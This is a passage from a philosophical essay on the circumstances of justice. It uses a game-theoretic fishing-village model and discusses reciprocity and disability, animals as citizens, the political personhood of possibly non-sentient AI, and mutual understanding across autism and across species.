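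People are also roughly equal in power. Some are much stronger or cleverer than others, but nobody can dominate the rest for long without help, since even the strongest person has to sleep. Hart thinks this fact, more than any other, explains why people accept a system of compromise and mutual forbearance. Without rough equality, the weak would have to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get and live under their "protection". He expects that several strong men would then gather followers and either fight one another or keep an uneasy peace.

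Hart's third truism is that altruism is limited. Angels would never be tempted to harm anyone, so they would not need rules of forbearance. Devils willing to destroy others at any cost to themselves could not keep such rules, because no threat would restrain them. Human beings fall in between. The case of the angels is less clear than Hart suggests. Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?*, argues that justice might still apply to people with no moral flaws. If two angels sincerely disagreed about which of two hungry families should have the last loaf, they wouldn't fight over it, but they might still want a fair way to decide.

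People need rules of property because resources are limited. Crops will not feed anyone if people trample the fields or take the grain before harvest. People also divide their labour, so they need rules for exchanging goods and making promises. A being that lived on sunlight would not need rules to protect crops and would not want anyone else's, so two species with different needs might find it easy to live in peace. They might also have little to offer each other.

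The last truism concerns understanding and strength of will. Most people can see that the rules benefit them in the long run, but everyone is sometimes tempted to break them for a short-term gain, and some people do. Organised punishment is therefore necessary, except in very small and close-knit societies. Hart thinks its main purpose is to assure those who would obey willingly that others will not exploit them. Beings with much less foresight than humans could not keep a rule that required an immediate sacrifice. Beings with perfect foresight and self-control might still need police, since selfish ones could see exactly when they would get away with cheating. Punishment also depends on rough equality, because a society cannot punish lawbreakers who are stronger than all its other members combined.

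### A repeated game

Game theory can make the point about equality more precise. In the example of the two fishing villages that detest each other but leave each other's nets alone, each village either forbears or attacks each season. The payoffs here are arbitrary and only for illustration. A village gets 5 if it attacks while the other forbears (T), 3 if both forbear (R), 1 if both attack (P) and 0 if it forbears while the other attacks (S).

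If the villages met only once, each would do better to attack whatever the other did, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Yet both would prefer peace to a feud. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *The Circumstances of Justice*, a game-theoretic treatment, uses it as an objection to the standard list, because the parties to a prisoner's dilemma can satisfy every condition and justice between them may still be impossible.

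Repetition can change this. Suppose each village forbears until the other attacks, and from then on attacks in every season. Let *w* be the weight a village gives to the next season compared with this one. It is a number between 0 and 1, and it is lower if the village cares little about the future or thinks the two may soon stop meeting. Permanent peace is worth R + *w*R + *w*²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − *w*). An attack brings T once and P in every later season, or T + *w*P/(1 − *w*) in total. Peace is at least as good as attacking if

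*w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers above, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that weight both options are worth exactly 6.

Suppose one village builds a harbour wall and hangs its nets behind it. The wall makes a feud less damaging to that village, so its P rises.

| Stronger village's payoff from a feud (P) | Its payoff from peace (R) | Lowest weight on the future at which it forbears |
|---|---|---|
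| 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 0.4 |

When P reaches 3, the stronger village is no worse off in a feud than at peace, and it will attack if it discounts the future at all. This is close to the situation of Hume's creatures. The weaker village is as willing to keep the peace as before, but this no longer protects it.

In the last row, the wall is still there, but the villages now trade, which makes peace worth 4 to the stronger one. The threshold falls to 0.4, lower than when the villages were equally strong and did not trade. A stronger neighbour may therefore be safer than an equal one if it has more to lose from a quarrel.

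Peace can last in this game, but it isn't guaranteed. If each village expects the other to attack every season, neither gains by stopping on its own. Permanent retaliation is also a dangerous policy for beings who may mistake an accident for an attack.

### What can replace equal strength

Trade gives the stronger side a reason to value peace. Hume similarly says that the boundaries of justice grow as people's connections do. People need rules first within a family, then among families that unite into a society, and then between societies that deal with one another for mutual advantage. But this works only if the weaker side can stop trading. If the walled village could seize the fish it now buys, the gains from trade would give it little reason to keep the peace.

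Alliances work by making a feud worse for the stronger side. If three small villages agree to answer any attack together, they might bring the walled village's P from 2.5 back to 1 and the threshold from 0.8 back to 0.5. Baier sees this possibility in Hume. But the strong can form alliances too, as Hume's men do against women. Organising an alliance also takes some communication and trust, which Hume's creatures, weak in mind as well as body, might not manage.

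A third party can protect the weak by punishing attacks. With the wall in place and P at 2.5, suppose a court fines whoever breaks the peace 2 points. The stronger village's gain from a surprise attack falls from 5 to 3, which is no more than it gets from peace, so it has no reason to attack even if it doesn't care about the future at all. This works even if the weaker village can't hurt anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories* describes law as a remedy for anarchy, in which the strong, cunning and ruthless prey on everyone else, but also as something tyrants can use to disguise lawless decisions. The court has to be stronger than the village it fines, and between two species there may be no such court, or only one that belongs to the stronger species.

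Of these substitutes, only sympathy can work without any threat or benefit. Suppose a feud leaves the walled village no worse off than peace (P is 3), but the village now gives the other village's payoffs half the weight of its own. The other village still gets 3 from peace, 0 when it forbears under attack and 1 from a feud. To the walled village, peace is then worth 4.5, a surprise attack 5 and a feud 3.5, so the threshold falls from 1 to about 0.33. If it gave the other village's payoffs more than two-thirds of the weight of its own, it would leave the nets alone even if the other village could never retaliate, which is roughly Hume's gentle usage. But people sympathise most easily with those who are close to them, so a strange and powerless species may get the least sympathy even though it may need it most.

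### Justice or a truce

The game doesn't show whether a peace is fair or is the kind of "protection" that Hart's strong men offer. In the last row of the table, the stronger village's payoff from peace rose from 3 to 4 because of trade. It would rise by the same amount if the stronger village instead demanded a tribute of 1 from its neighbour every season. The weaker village would then get 2 from peace instead of 3, but it would still do better to pay than to fight if it gave the future a weight of at least 0.75. Few people would call this peace just, even though both sides would have reason to keep it.

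The Notre Dame review explains that Hume also recognizes a moral obligation to keep the rules of justice, distinct from the "interested" one. People have an interest in a system of property and promises because they could not live together without it. But they also expect a borrower to repay a loan even when she would gain by keeping the money, and interest doesn't explain why they think better of her for repaying it. Hume thinks the moral obligation comes from sympathy. People take on a sense of society's interests, so they approve of conduct that serves those interests and disapprove of conduct that harms them.

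Philosophers disagree about how much self-interest remains in this second stage. On David Gauthier's reading, a person's obligation still depends partly on her own interest in the rules. Cruise replies that self-interest keeps the rules stable, but that they are just because people judging from a neutral standpoint would approve of their tendency to benefit each person. Hope (2010), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, also denies that Hume builds an idea of justice as mutual advantage into the background conditions for justice. Cruise's reading seems to better explain why a villager does wrong by cutting a net even when nobody could ever catch him.

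But if the neutral standpoint includes everyone's interests, the harbour wall should make less difference than Hume thinks. The weaker village loses as much as before when someone cuts its nets, and an observer who sympathised with it would still disapprove. Hume could reply that the observer now disapproves of the act as cruel but no longer as unjust, because no useful convention protects these nets any more. Yet Baier's example of children shows that a convention can protect those who have no power to enforce it. The members of the stronger village could agree among themselves that the nets belong to their neighbours, and punish any of their own who cut one. The neighbours would then have something much closer to a right than to a favour.

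So Hume was too quick to call the absence of justice a "necessary consequence" of extreme weakness. His argument does explain why equals so often arrive at rules without being especially kind, and why the weak cannot count on the strong to do the same. It does not show that the strong owe the weak nothing but kindness. (Whether a being must be able to reciprocate in order to have such claims is a further question, and critics such as Martha Nussbaum object that a theory which requires it leaves out the people who most need protection.)

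While both villages' nets hang in the open, an outsider may not be able to tell from their behaviour whether they have a truce or an ethics. The difference is easier to see once one village has its wall. If its people start cutting the other village's nets that season, they were probably keeping a truce. If they go on leaving the nets alone, and feel that a neighbour is entitled to complain when one of them does cut a net, that suggests an ethics.

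## Whether membership requires reciprocity

The weaker fishing village cannot hit back once its neighbour has a wall, but its people can still sell fish and make and keep promises. Some people can do none of these things. The philosopher Eva Kittay has written about her daughter Sesha, who has profound intellectual disabilities and will never bargain with anyone. If people have duties of justice only to those who can return them, they have no such duties to Sesha or to pigs.

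This exclusion problem mainly affects contractarian theories, which look for fair terms in an agreement among people who cooperate. Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, call it the "outlier problem". Nobody in the debate concludes that people may let Sesha starve, and even Hume thought humans owed gentle usage to the powerless species he imagined. But a claim of justice is worth more than a claim to kindness. Suppose a town closes a day centre for disabled adults to pay for a concert hall. The town has become less kind, but someone can complain on their behalf that it has wronged them only if they had a claim of justice to the centre.

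Few people think that a baby with a fatal illness, who will never do any work, has weaker claims than a healthy baby. So the expectation that most babies will grow up to do their share doesn't seem to explain why we include them.

### Contributors and subjects

In a 1990 article, Allen Buchanan named the two sides of this dispute. In theories of justice as reciprocity, only those who can contribute to a cooperative scheme have claims of justice to what it produces. In subject-centred theories, a being's basic claims depend on its own features, such as its needs, not on its power to help or harm others.

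Hume is among those who think membership requires reciprocity. *Liberal Dependency Care versus Subject-Centered Liberal Justice* compares his view to an arch, in which each stone stays up only because the others do. On this view, someone too weak to help support the others cannot be a member. The image helps Hume less than it seems to, because arches are built to carry things that do nothing to hold them up.

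Buchanan also pointed out that a person's ability to contribute depends on the scheme of cooperation. A man who cannot read may be a valuable farmhand but unemployable in an office. If his society gives up farming for office work, he may reasonably ask whether it took his interests into account. We cannot easily answer him with a theory that gives claims only to contributors, because we have to know what the scheme is before we can tell who contributes. This argument works well for the farmhand but less well for Sesha, who could not do a job of the usual kind in any economy.

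John Rawls's position on reciprocity is harder to classify. He asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their talents and social position. Someone who may turn out to be poor has good reason to choose rules that protect the poor. But Rawls also stipulates that everyone concerned will be "fully cooperating" throughout adult life, and he assumes that this leaves out people with severe and permanent disabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) explains that the people behind the veil therefore know they will not have such a disability, so they have no selfish reason to provide for those who do, and some reason not to, because provision costs money. Rawls left the matter for legislators to settle later.

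The stipulation excludes some of the worst-off people from the group Rawls calls the least advantaged. He permits economic inequalities only if they benefit this group as much as possible, but as Farrelly (2004) notes in *Contemporary Political Theory*, his definition of the group leaves out severely disabled people.

Henry Richardson proposes to drop the stipulation and let the people behind the veil consider that they might be severely disabled. Martha Nussbaum concedes that this would largely solve the problem, but she thinks the theory would no longer be a contract theory, because it would have given up reciprocity and the rough equality of the parties. She seems right, though the loss may not matter much. Cynthia Stark would change less, keeping the stipulation when people choose the basic principles and lifting it when they write a constitution. Harry Brighouse points out that relaxing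 the demand for cooperation isn't enough, because Rawls also requires two "moral powers", a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form and revise a conception of one's own good. Sophia Wong replies that people with severe intellectual disabilities can acquire these powers with enough support. This is surely true of some people, but a theory that relies on support still leaves out anyone for whom no amount will be enough.

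In *Reciprocity and the Case of Disability in Contractarian Theories of Justice*, Cai (2018) argues that the tension comes entirely from confusing two roles of reciprocity. The roles do seem distinct, since reciprocity can determine what people owe if they are able to contribute without also determining who has a claim. For example, a village may expect every able adult who eats the bread to help with the harvest, and it may resent a strong man who stays in bed, but it does not follow that his bedridden grandmother has no claim to bread. The view that reciprocity determines both needs a further argument, which Hume's appeal to usefulness does not supply.

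### Bargainers who may need help themselves

Lawrence Becker argues that even a "tough crowd" of selfish, hard bargainers would accept a broad notion of reciprocity. Each of them knows that he, or someone he loves, is likely to be ill, injured or frail one day, so they would put health on the list of basic goods that society provides. Becker hopes that a serious commitment to health would answer most questions of justice about disability. He adds that the bargainers must include psychological health, especially the kind that active, rational agency requires.

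Becker's argument requires almost nothing of the weaker party. Any of the bargainers might have a child like Sesha, and that is enough reason for them to protect her even if she gives nothing back. Her protection is one-sided, but the others provide it through an arrangement for their mutual benefit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that the tough crowd would be as careful as Becker hopes, since they might think of health as little more than survival and comfort. A deeper problem is that people insure themselves only against risks they run, and no bargainer will ever turn into a pig. If a reliable test assured the bargainers that none of their future children or grandchildren would have Sesha's condition, they would also lose their reason to provide for the people who already had it, although those people would need as much help as before. Becker gives selfish people a good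 reason to vote for decent services, but he doesn't explain why disabled people have a claim to them.

### Trust in place of bargaining

Silvers and Francis keep the social contract but propose that its parties build trust instead of bargaining. They think philosophers have modelled the social contract on a nineteenth-century legal idea that a contract is valid only if each side gets something in exchange. An older idea required only that the parties have a sufficient reason to agree, which might be concern for somebody else. Silvers and Francis borrow Annette Baier's account of trust, in which a person accepts that someone else has power over something she cares about and is confident that he won't use that power to do harm. Baier's example is the handshake, which began as a way for each party to put his weapon hand in the other's grip.

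Trust requires much less of the weaker party than bargaining does. Small children trust people, and Silvers and Francis observe that Sesha clearly does too, and that she stops trusting people who turn out not to deserve it. They exclude only people who cannot respond to others at all, such as those in deep comas. They reject the suggestion that autistic people cannot trust, but add in a footnote that trusting may take them much more effort. They give no evidence for the footnote's claim, and an autistic person who finds others hard to trust may simply have met many unreliable people.

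It isn't obvious what Sesha's trust contributes to anyone else. Silvers and Francis answer with indirect reciprocity, in which people who do good benefit in return from third parties. Someone who honours Sesha's trust gets nothing back from her and would suffer no penalty for letting her down. Neighbours who hear about it learn that he is reliable even when he has nothing to gain, so they are more willing to cooperate with him and with each other. Hume describes a farmer whose corn will ripen a day after his neighbour's. The farmer won't help with the neighbour's harvest, because he would then have to depend on someone who no longer needed his help, and so both lose corn. Silvers and Francis remark that the farmer is refusing to enter a position very like the one many disabled people are always in. If he knew that his neighbour dealt honestly with people in that position, he might take the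 risk.

One worry is that trusting people are easy to exploit. Silvers and Francis reply that bargaining doesn't prevent exploitation by itself either. Equals who expect some of them to become strong and others weak might gamble on rules that favour the strong, unless we also assume they dislike risk. Exploitation, however, destroys trust. Their example is the sheltered workshop, where blind people made brooms for much less than ordinary wages and without minimum-wage protection. Jacobus tenBroek, who founded the National Federation of the Blind, wanted to abolish these workshops, partly because they eroded trust in America's commitment to democracy.

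Silvers and Francis admit that they don't have a full account of exploitation, and the example shows why they need one. If a workshop's workers were content and the public never heard about their wages, the workshop might not damage anyone's trust, but the wages would be just as unfair. Loss of trust seems to be a common effect and a useful warning of injustice, but not what makes the treatment unjust.

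The account also covers some animals. In George Pitcher's *The Dogs Who Came to Stay*, a feral dog slowly comes to trust two people, who have to avoid frightening it and put up with habits that make no sense to them. The dog, in turn, refrains from biting and puts up with their habits. It cannot state a rule, but its reactions help determine the household's rules. This is a form of mutual forbearance, but it falls short of mutual accountability because the dog cannot ask for an explanation, though it can withdraw its trust.

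But on this account, only animals able to trust humans can have a claim to be treated in a trustworthy way. Silvers and Francis accept that people had no obligations of justice to animals before they domesticated any, and they think the clearest injustice in eating animals would be to eat one's own pets. A farmer could then owe his pigs less by making sure they never got to know him. Cruelty to the pigs might still make other people trust him less, as Silvers and Francis say of a man who whips his horse, but then the pigs' protection would depend on whether other people saw the cruelty.

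### Claims that require nothing in return

Eva Kittay starts from dependency instead of agreement. Everyone is helpless at first, many people are helpless again at the end, and some need care all their lives. Somebody has to provide that care, and carers cannot compete on equal terms with people who have no one to look after. Kittay argues that Rawls's theory leaves out both dependents and carers because it starts with fully productive citizens. In *Love's Labor* (1999) she proposes a principle named after the doula, a woman who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. The principle is that society should support carers in the same way as carers support those who depend on them.

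Kittay's theory keeps an element of reciprocity but requires none from Sesha. Her mother cares for her, and other people, whose own mothers once cared for them, owe her mother the means to do it. Kittay thinks each person can claim care because they are some mother's child. Carers and their fellow citizens can hold one another to account for whether Sesha receives it. The theory works very well for human families but offers less guidance about a wolf, which mainly needs people to stay away.

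In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum uses her capabilities approach to argue that a just society must bring every citizen up to a threshold in a list of central capabilities, including bodily health, play, friendship and some control over one's surroundings. People have a claim to these things because a life with human dignity requires them, whether or not they can contribute anything. She applies the same reasoning to other animals, with a different idea of a good life for each kind. A well-fed bird in a cage too small for flight still lacks something it has a claim to. Her account gives the weaker party a right to one-sided protection, and requires only that it have a life of its own that can go well or badly.

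Silvers and Francis object that both theories require transfers from more capable people to less capable ones, which can breed resentment, and that they cast disabled people as passive recipients. The objection about resentment is weak, because people who resent a tax may still owe it. The one about passivity is more serious, because disabled people have a long history of being looked after in ways they did not want. But a right to be cared for need not make anyone passive. Silvers and Francis themselves cite Kittay's essay "Not My Way, Sesha, Your Way, Slowly" as evidence that people with severe intellectual disabilities actively shape their relationships. A good carer can find out what Sesha wants and let her set the pace, without making her right to be cared for depend on whether she can express a preference.

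### Animals as citizens and neighbours

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals should be fellow citizens, not just recipients of protection. Humans brought these animals into society and bred them to depend on it, so it would be unjust either to exploit them or to turn them out. A citizen, in their sense, can express a good of her own, comply with social norms and help shape them. Many animals can do each of these to some degree if people who know them well help to interpret them, an idea the two take from work on intellectual disability. For example, a dog can show that it wants to go out and can learn not to knock children over, which citizenship makes one of its duties. A council can also watch how dogs use a park and rearrange it to suit them.

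On this view, domesticated animals would have one-sided protection and a good deal of mutual forbearance, but their part in shaping the rules is more doubtful. A person has to interpret what a dog wants and decide how much weight to give it, and an owner can easily conclude that the dog wants what he wants. Someone interpreting a person who does not speak can make the same mistake, which is a reason to choose interpreters carefully and check their work. Perhaps we should do the same for dogs.

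Because wild animals that avoid people cannot be citizens, Donaldson and Kymlicka treat them as sovereign communities. (They give pigeons, rats and other untamed animals that live among people an intermediate status, similar to that of foreign residents.) In their view, humans should treat a forest's inhabitants roughly as one nation should treat another, without seizing their territory or poisoning it. Sovereignty requires only that the animals be able to manage by themselves. The protection is one-sided, since a bear that leaves a village alone isn't keeping to an agreement.

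Oscar Horta objects that most wild animals die in pain soon after birth. If a human nation were in that condition, its neighbours would try to help rather than praise its independence. Donaldson and Kymlicka believe that wild animals are competent to handle the dangers of their habitats, and that constant intervention would turn the wild into a zoo. Their view is more convincing for wolves than for frogs, most of which die young.

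### Moral significance without qualifying capacities

All these accounts except Kittay's look for something that the weaker party has or can do, even if it is only to trust or to flourish. Alice Crary doubts that moral significance depends on any such trait or ability. In *Inside Ethics*, as a symposium in Syndicate sets out her argument, she claims that understanding what an animal or a person is doing requires knowing what matters in the life of such a creature. A researcher who mistook a dog's excitement at getting a treat for jealousy would not know what place jealousy has in a dog's life. But an idea of what matters in a life is already an ethical idea. Crary concludes that humans and animals have moral characteristics that an observer can discover, not values that people add to a neutral scientific description. She argues that this holds for every human and animal, whatever their capacities.

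This protects people in permanent comas, whom Silvers and Francis leave out, and asks nothing of them in return. Critics in the symposium are sympathetic but think the argument goes too fast. Anne-Marie Søndergaard Christensen questions Crary's steps from seeing the point of an action to knowing what matters in a life, and from there to ethics. A good hunter knows what matters to a deer and uses that knowledge to shoot it. Crary could answer that the hunter still sees the deer, unlike a stone, as a creature with a life to lose. That seems true, but it doesn't settle how much the deer's life should count against the hunter's interest in eating it. Avner Baz agrees with much of the book but isn't sure what it means to call a moral characteristic empirically discoverable, or whether any clear meaning would make the claim both true and as important as Crary thinks.

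Even so, Crary's view fits how many people react to the exclusion problem. They think that anyone who needs proof of Sesha's abilities before admitting that she matters has already made a mistake.

### Members that may feel nothing

Suppose a machine negotiates, keeps its agreements and gives sensible reasons when someone complains about it, but has no feelings or experiences. It can do most of what Sesha cannot, so theories of justice as reciprocity have trouble excluding it. Subject-centred theories have trouble including it, because it may not have a life that goes well or badly for it.

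In *Artificial Persons* (July 2026), Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that such a machine could be a full person in Rawls's political sense. They draw on Rawls's later work, which begins from the fact that reasonable citizens disagree deeply about religion, morality and the nature of the mind. If citizens are to justify basic laws to one another, they cannot rely on doctrines that some of them reasonably reject, so their political idea of a person cannot depend on a theory of consciousness. Rawls's idea of a person depends only on the two moral powers. One of these, a sense of justice, is the ability to understand fair terms, apply them and be moved to act on them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, a term they use for all conscious experience.

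They do not think any current AI system has these powers, or that a later one will develop them unplanned. A person has to keep its commitments over time, so engineers would probably have to deliberately give such a system a lasting memory and stable dispositions.

Rawlsians who dislike the conclusion could add sentience to the definition of a person, or give up the definition. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject both moves, mainly because either would build a disputed doctrine into politics. They also reject giving artificial persons exactly the same rights as human beings, because the two differ too much. They tentatively favour accepting artificial persons and working out anew what the two kinds would owe each other.

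The argument is most vulnerable in what it says about the powers themselves. Being "moved" to act justly may mean feeling a pull towards doing so, or just being reliably disposed to do it for the right reason, and the argument needs the second reading. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, starts from the opposite assumption, that an AI with no conscious experience falls far short of being a person. If he is right, someone who breaks a promise to the machine may harm whoever was relying on it but does not wrong the machine. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that people owe each other much more than pleasant feelings, and that a being with ends of its own can have claims about them. Their reply helps explain how such a machine could demand and give reasons, as mutual accountability requires, but it is less clear that anyone could wrong the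 machine.

Rawls made the two powers both necessary and sufficient for full political standing. Someone who accepts his whole definition may therefore admit the machine and exclude Sesha, which would be a strange result for a theory of justice. But the argument for artificial persons requires only that the powers be sufficient, so someone can accept that argument and still hold that Sesha's claims rest on something else.

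Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, argue that humans and machines cannot share any duties. Following Christine Korsgaard, they say that a duty binds two parties only if each could accept it in the other's place. A shopkeeper who demands that a bank judge her loan application on its merits must accept that she would owe the same to the bank clerk if they changed places. They argue that a machine cannot change places with her because it isn't mortal or vulnerable as she is and doesn't justify its actions by moral norms as humans do.

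The test is good at catching people who make exceptions for themselves, but Brand and Nannini make it too strict. They say the parties must be human, which would also rule out a reasonable Martian. A machine that had to pay for its own repairs could take the role of borrower or lender without being mortal. Their point about justification is better, since a machine that only imitated moral reasoning could not really accept a duty in anyone's place. But other machines might do more than imitate it. The test does not apply to children and animals, but Brand and Nannini set these cases aside because, they say, AI systems always replace fully rational people such as bank clerks. That explains why more is at stake when a machine decides about a loan, but it doesn't show that no machine could share a duty.

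Shibata (2017), in *Toward Robot Ethics through the Ethics of Autism*, takes seriously the possibility that robots could have the same rights and duties as humans. He doesn't think doubts about whether robots have feelings would rule this out, because nobody can prove that other people have feelings either, and humans formed moral communities without that proof. The comparison is imperfect, since other people have bodies like ours and share our ancestry, and robots don't. Shibata is more worried about practical differences. A robot might live indefinitely, exist in many identical copies, or erase its memory of a murder before anyone could punish it.

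Schwitzgebel likewise thinks the moral problems become more perplexing when an AI differs greatly from humans in ways that matter morally. An ethics that developed among beings with one body each may not suit beings that can merge or split. Suppose a machine borrows money and then divides into two, each of which remembers signing for the loan. The lender could reasonably ask either one to repay it, but could hardly ask both to repay it in full. If the machine makes a thousand copies of itself the day before an election, giving each person one vote becomes unfair to its neighbours. Humans and machines might agree that copies share a single vote and a single debt. They would then need to decide what happens when the copies begin to disagree, or when two machines that voted for different parties merge.

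## How much mutual understanding is needed, and how much there is

Humans and machines could not agree that copies share a vote unless each side knew what the other meant by agreeing. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." His remark suggests that very different beings might never understand each other well enough to agree.

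Wittgenstein thought that words have meaning only against a background of shared activities and reactions, which he called a form of life. A linguist could presumably learn a lion's vocabulary like any other, but on this view that would not be enough to understand the lion. A child learns to say "sorry" among people who take offence, make up and remember who did what. If lions do none of these things and one told a farmer he was sorry about her goat, she would not understand what he meant by it, even if she knew every word. Shortly before he mentions the lion, Wittgenstein describes travellers who have mastered the language of a strange country and still can't make sense of the people there.

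Lions may be too familiar to be a good example of beings we couldn't understand. They eat, sleep, nurse their cubs and chase off rivals, and people who live near them know what a snarl means. If a lion could talk, we would probably understand what it said about hunger much better than what it said about apologies. Two beings can share part of a form of life, so it matters whether they share the part that a particular moral relation depends on.

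### Seeing what someone is about to do

The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Autistic autobiography* (2009), used Wittgenstein's idea to think about autism. He started from the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's 1929 observation that people's behaviour is very often "a good picture of their inner life". For example, when a toddler is about to throw a toy instead of handing it over, adults usually see it in the way she moves her arm, without having to work it out. Hacking called such cases "Köhler's phenomena" and thought they were the bedrock on which people build a shared form of life.

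Hacking believed that many autistic people do not see other people's intentions in this way and have to infer them. *Autism and the Sensory Disruption of Social Experience* reports a similar claim by Dan Zahavi and Josef Parnas, that autistic people think their way through social encounters because they lack an immediate grasp of what is going on. But Hacking added that most people cannot see what a severely autistic person feels or wants, and may wonder whether he has many intentions at all. Dinishak (2021), in *Autistic autobiography and hermeneutical injustice*, therefore describes Köhler's phenomena as missing between the two groups rather than from autistic people.

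Autistic and non-autistic people have each compared the other group to aliens. In a second essay of 2009, *Humans, aliens & autism*, Hacking recalls that Temple Grandin, who is autistic, told the neurologist Oliver Sacks that she often felt like "an anthropologist on Mars". Some autistic people joke about a planet called Aspergia, whose inhabitants now live in exile on Earth among creatures they find very odd. The campaign group Cure Autism Now distributed an advertisement in which a father asked listeners to imagine aliens stealing one child in every two hundred. Hacking calls this a nasty variant of the old myth of the changeling, and makes clear that he does not regard autistic people as aliens.

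Hacking thought Grandin's choice of Mars was significant. When Europeans first reached Papua New Guinea, they and the inhabitants found each other's customs very strange, but they were soon talking, inventing mixed languages and taking advantage of each other. Hacking thought they could do this because they could already see a good deal in each other's behaviour. An anthropologist on Mars would have nothing like that to start from.

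This contrast is surely too sharp, since the people it separates often grow up in the same families. Grandin also managed to explain herself to Sacks, who took the title of a book from her description.

Cull (2014), in *Can the 'Theory of Mind' Hypothesis Survive*, questions the claim that autistic and non-autistic people both fail to understand each other, which the philosopher Victoria McGeer took up from Hacking. He could find no experiment in McGeer's work to support it. He also points to a 1940s film of moving shapes by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel. Non-autistic viewers overwhelmingly describe the triangles in it as characters with feelings. Cull finds it odd that people who can see a drama between two triangles should see nothing in an autistic person's behaviour. He allows that they might see the wrong thing, which is different from seeing nothing, but only experiments could settle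 what they see.

Confidently misreading others is probably a greater threat to a common ethics than being puzzled by them, because people who are sure they have seen an intention rarely ask about it. The woman whose friend told her that she looked fat and haggard may well have seen callousness in him at once, as someone sees that a toddler is about to throw a toy. If she had seen no intention at all, she would have had an obvious reason to ask what he meant.

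Dinishak accepts much of Hacking's account but questions his view that non-autistic people can only infer what autistic people feel. She suggests they might learn to see it by paying attention to how autistic people describe their own lives, much as a birdwatcher learns to see a hawk where other people see a dot. She quotes the autistic writer Julia Bascom, who flaps both hands to express many things, including a request to slow down and delight at "the best thing ever". Strangers may take offence when Bascom only means that a menu feels nice, but someone called Terra reads the flapping better than she reads Bascom's face. Dinishak uses the strangers to illustrate what is missing between the two groups. Terra's case seems just as important, because it suggests that people can acquire some of the bedrock by spending time together.

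### Davidson on interpretation

Donald Davidson's work on interpretation gives a reason to be more hopeful about the lion. Suppose the visitor to the talking bees knows none of their language. Whenever it starts to rain, the bees make a certain buzz and go indoors. He can translate the buzz as "it's raining" only if he assumes that the bees generally believe it is raining when it is. If they might believe anything at all, the buzz could just as well mean that the sun has come out.

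What a speaker is willing to say depends both on what she believes and on what her words mean, and the visitor knows neither. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The visitor should assume that the bees are mostly right, by his own view, about plain matters, and choose translations that make them so. This assumption is a necessity rather than a kindness, because an interpreter could not begin without it.

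The bees and the visitor can therefore disagree only if they also agree about a great deal. If his translations implied that bees think rain is dry and honey is poisonous, he should conclude that he had mistranslated them. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson goes further and argues that if we could translate nothing a creature said, we would have no good reason to think it was speaking a language. On this view, we have reason to think the lion is talking only if we can understand much of what he says.

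Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that this makes reality depend on what we can grasp. A community of people who never developed beyond the mental age of nine could not understand much of modern physics, and there might be beings who understand much that we, likewise, could not. Nagel seems right that a lion might have thoughts we could never translate, but an agreement between us and the lion would have to rely on thoughts that both sides could recognise.

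The agreement Davidson requires may also be too limited to support a shared ethics. To understand a bee as killing her brother to save honey, the visitor has to assume that she wants the hive to survive and knows that bees starve without food, but not that she thinks her brother's life matters. Davidson later argued that interpreters must find common ground in values as well as beliefs, but a shared dislike of starvation might be enough. If Davidson's argument works, the bee and the visitor can discuss her brother, but they may still never agree about what to do with him.

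Wittgenstein also thought that people who communicate must agree in many of their judgements, so his view is closer to Davidson's than his remark about the lion suggests. Neither argument gives much reason to doubt that human beings can understand each other. Autistic and non-autistic people, for example, agree that rain is wet, and they share many needs and activities. How well they understand each other in practice is a question for psychologists.

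### The double empathy problem

Damian Milton set out the double empathy problem in 2012. *The social self* quotes his definition, a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors", which becomes more marked the more differently the two perceive the world. Mutual understanding can break down between any two people, but this is more likely when their dispositions are very different. Both people then have a problem, but others tend to blame only one of them. *Overcoming the Double Empathy Problem Within Pairs of Autistic and Non-autistic Adults* explains that non-autistic people seldom have such breakdowns with one another, or repair them easily when they do, so when one occurs with an autistic person, they assume the autistic person caused it. A Dane who always understood other Danes could reason in the same way about the first Portuguese speaker she met.

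Milton's thesis competes with the older view that the difficulty arises because autistic people lack some social ability that others have. The two views lead to different predictions about how well people will communicate.

| Who is communicating | If the difficulty lies in autistic people | If it lies in the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Two non-autistic people | Well | Well |
| One autistic and one non-autistic person | Less well | Less well |
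| Two autistic people | Worst of all | Well |

A bad conversation between an autistic and a non-autistic person therefore supports neither view over the other. Conversations between two autistic people are a better test. Milton's thesis also predicts that non-autistic people will often misread autistic people, which the older view gives no particular reason to expect.

Several experiments have found such misreading. In 2016, Rosanna Edey and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic people to portray mental states by moving triangles. Non-autistic viewers recognised these states less well when an autistic person had moved the triangles. This partly answers Cull, because it suggests that people who readily see a drama between triangles may still misinterpret it. The same year, Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues filmed people's reactions to events such as hearing a joke, and asked non-autistic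 viewers which event each person had just experienced. The viewers were less accurate when the person was autistic, although they mostly found autistic people no less expressive.

In *Do you feel me?*, Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) showed members of the general population videos of people describing emotional events in their lives. The viewers found it significantly harder to track the intensity of autistic narrators' emotions, especially when the narrators were happy or sad.

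These experiments show that non-autistic people are good at reading people like themselves, rather than people in general. But the results do not show that autistic people would have done any better with the same clips, and some people's feelings may be hard for anyone to read.

### Passing on a story

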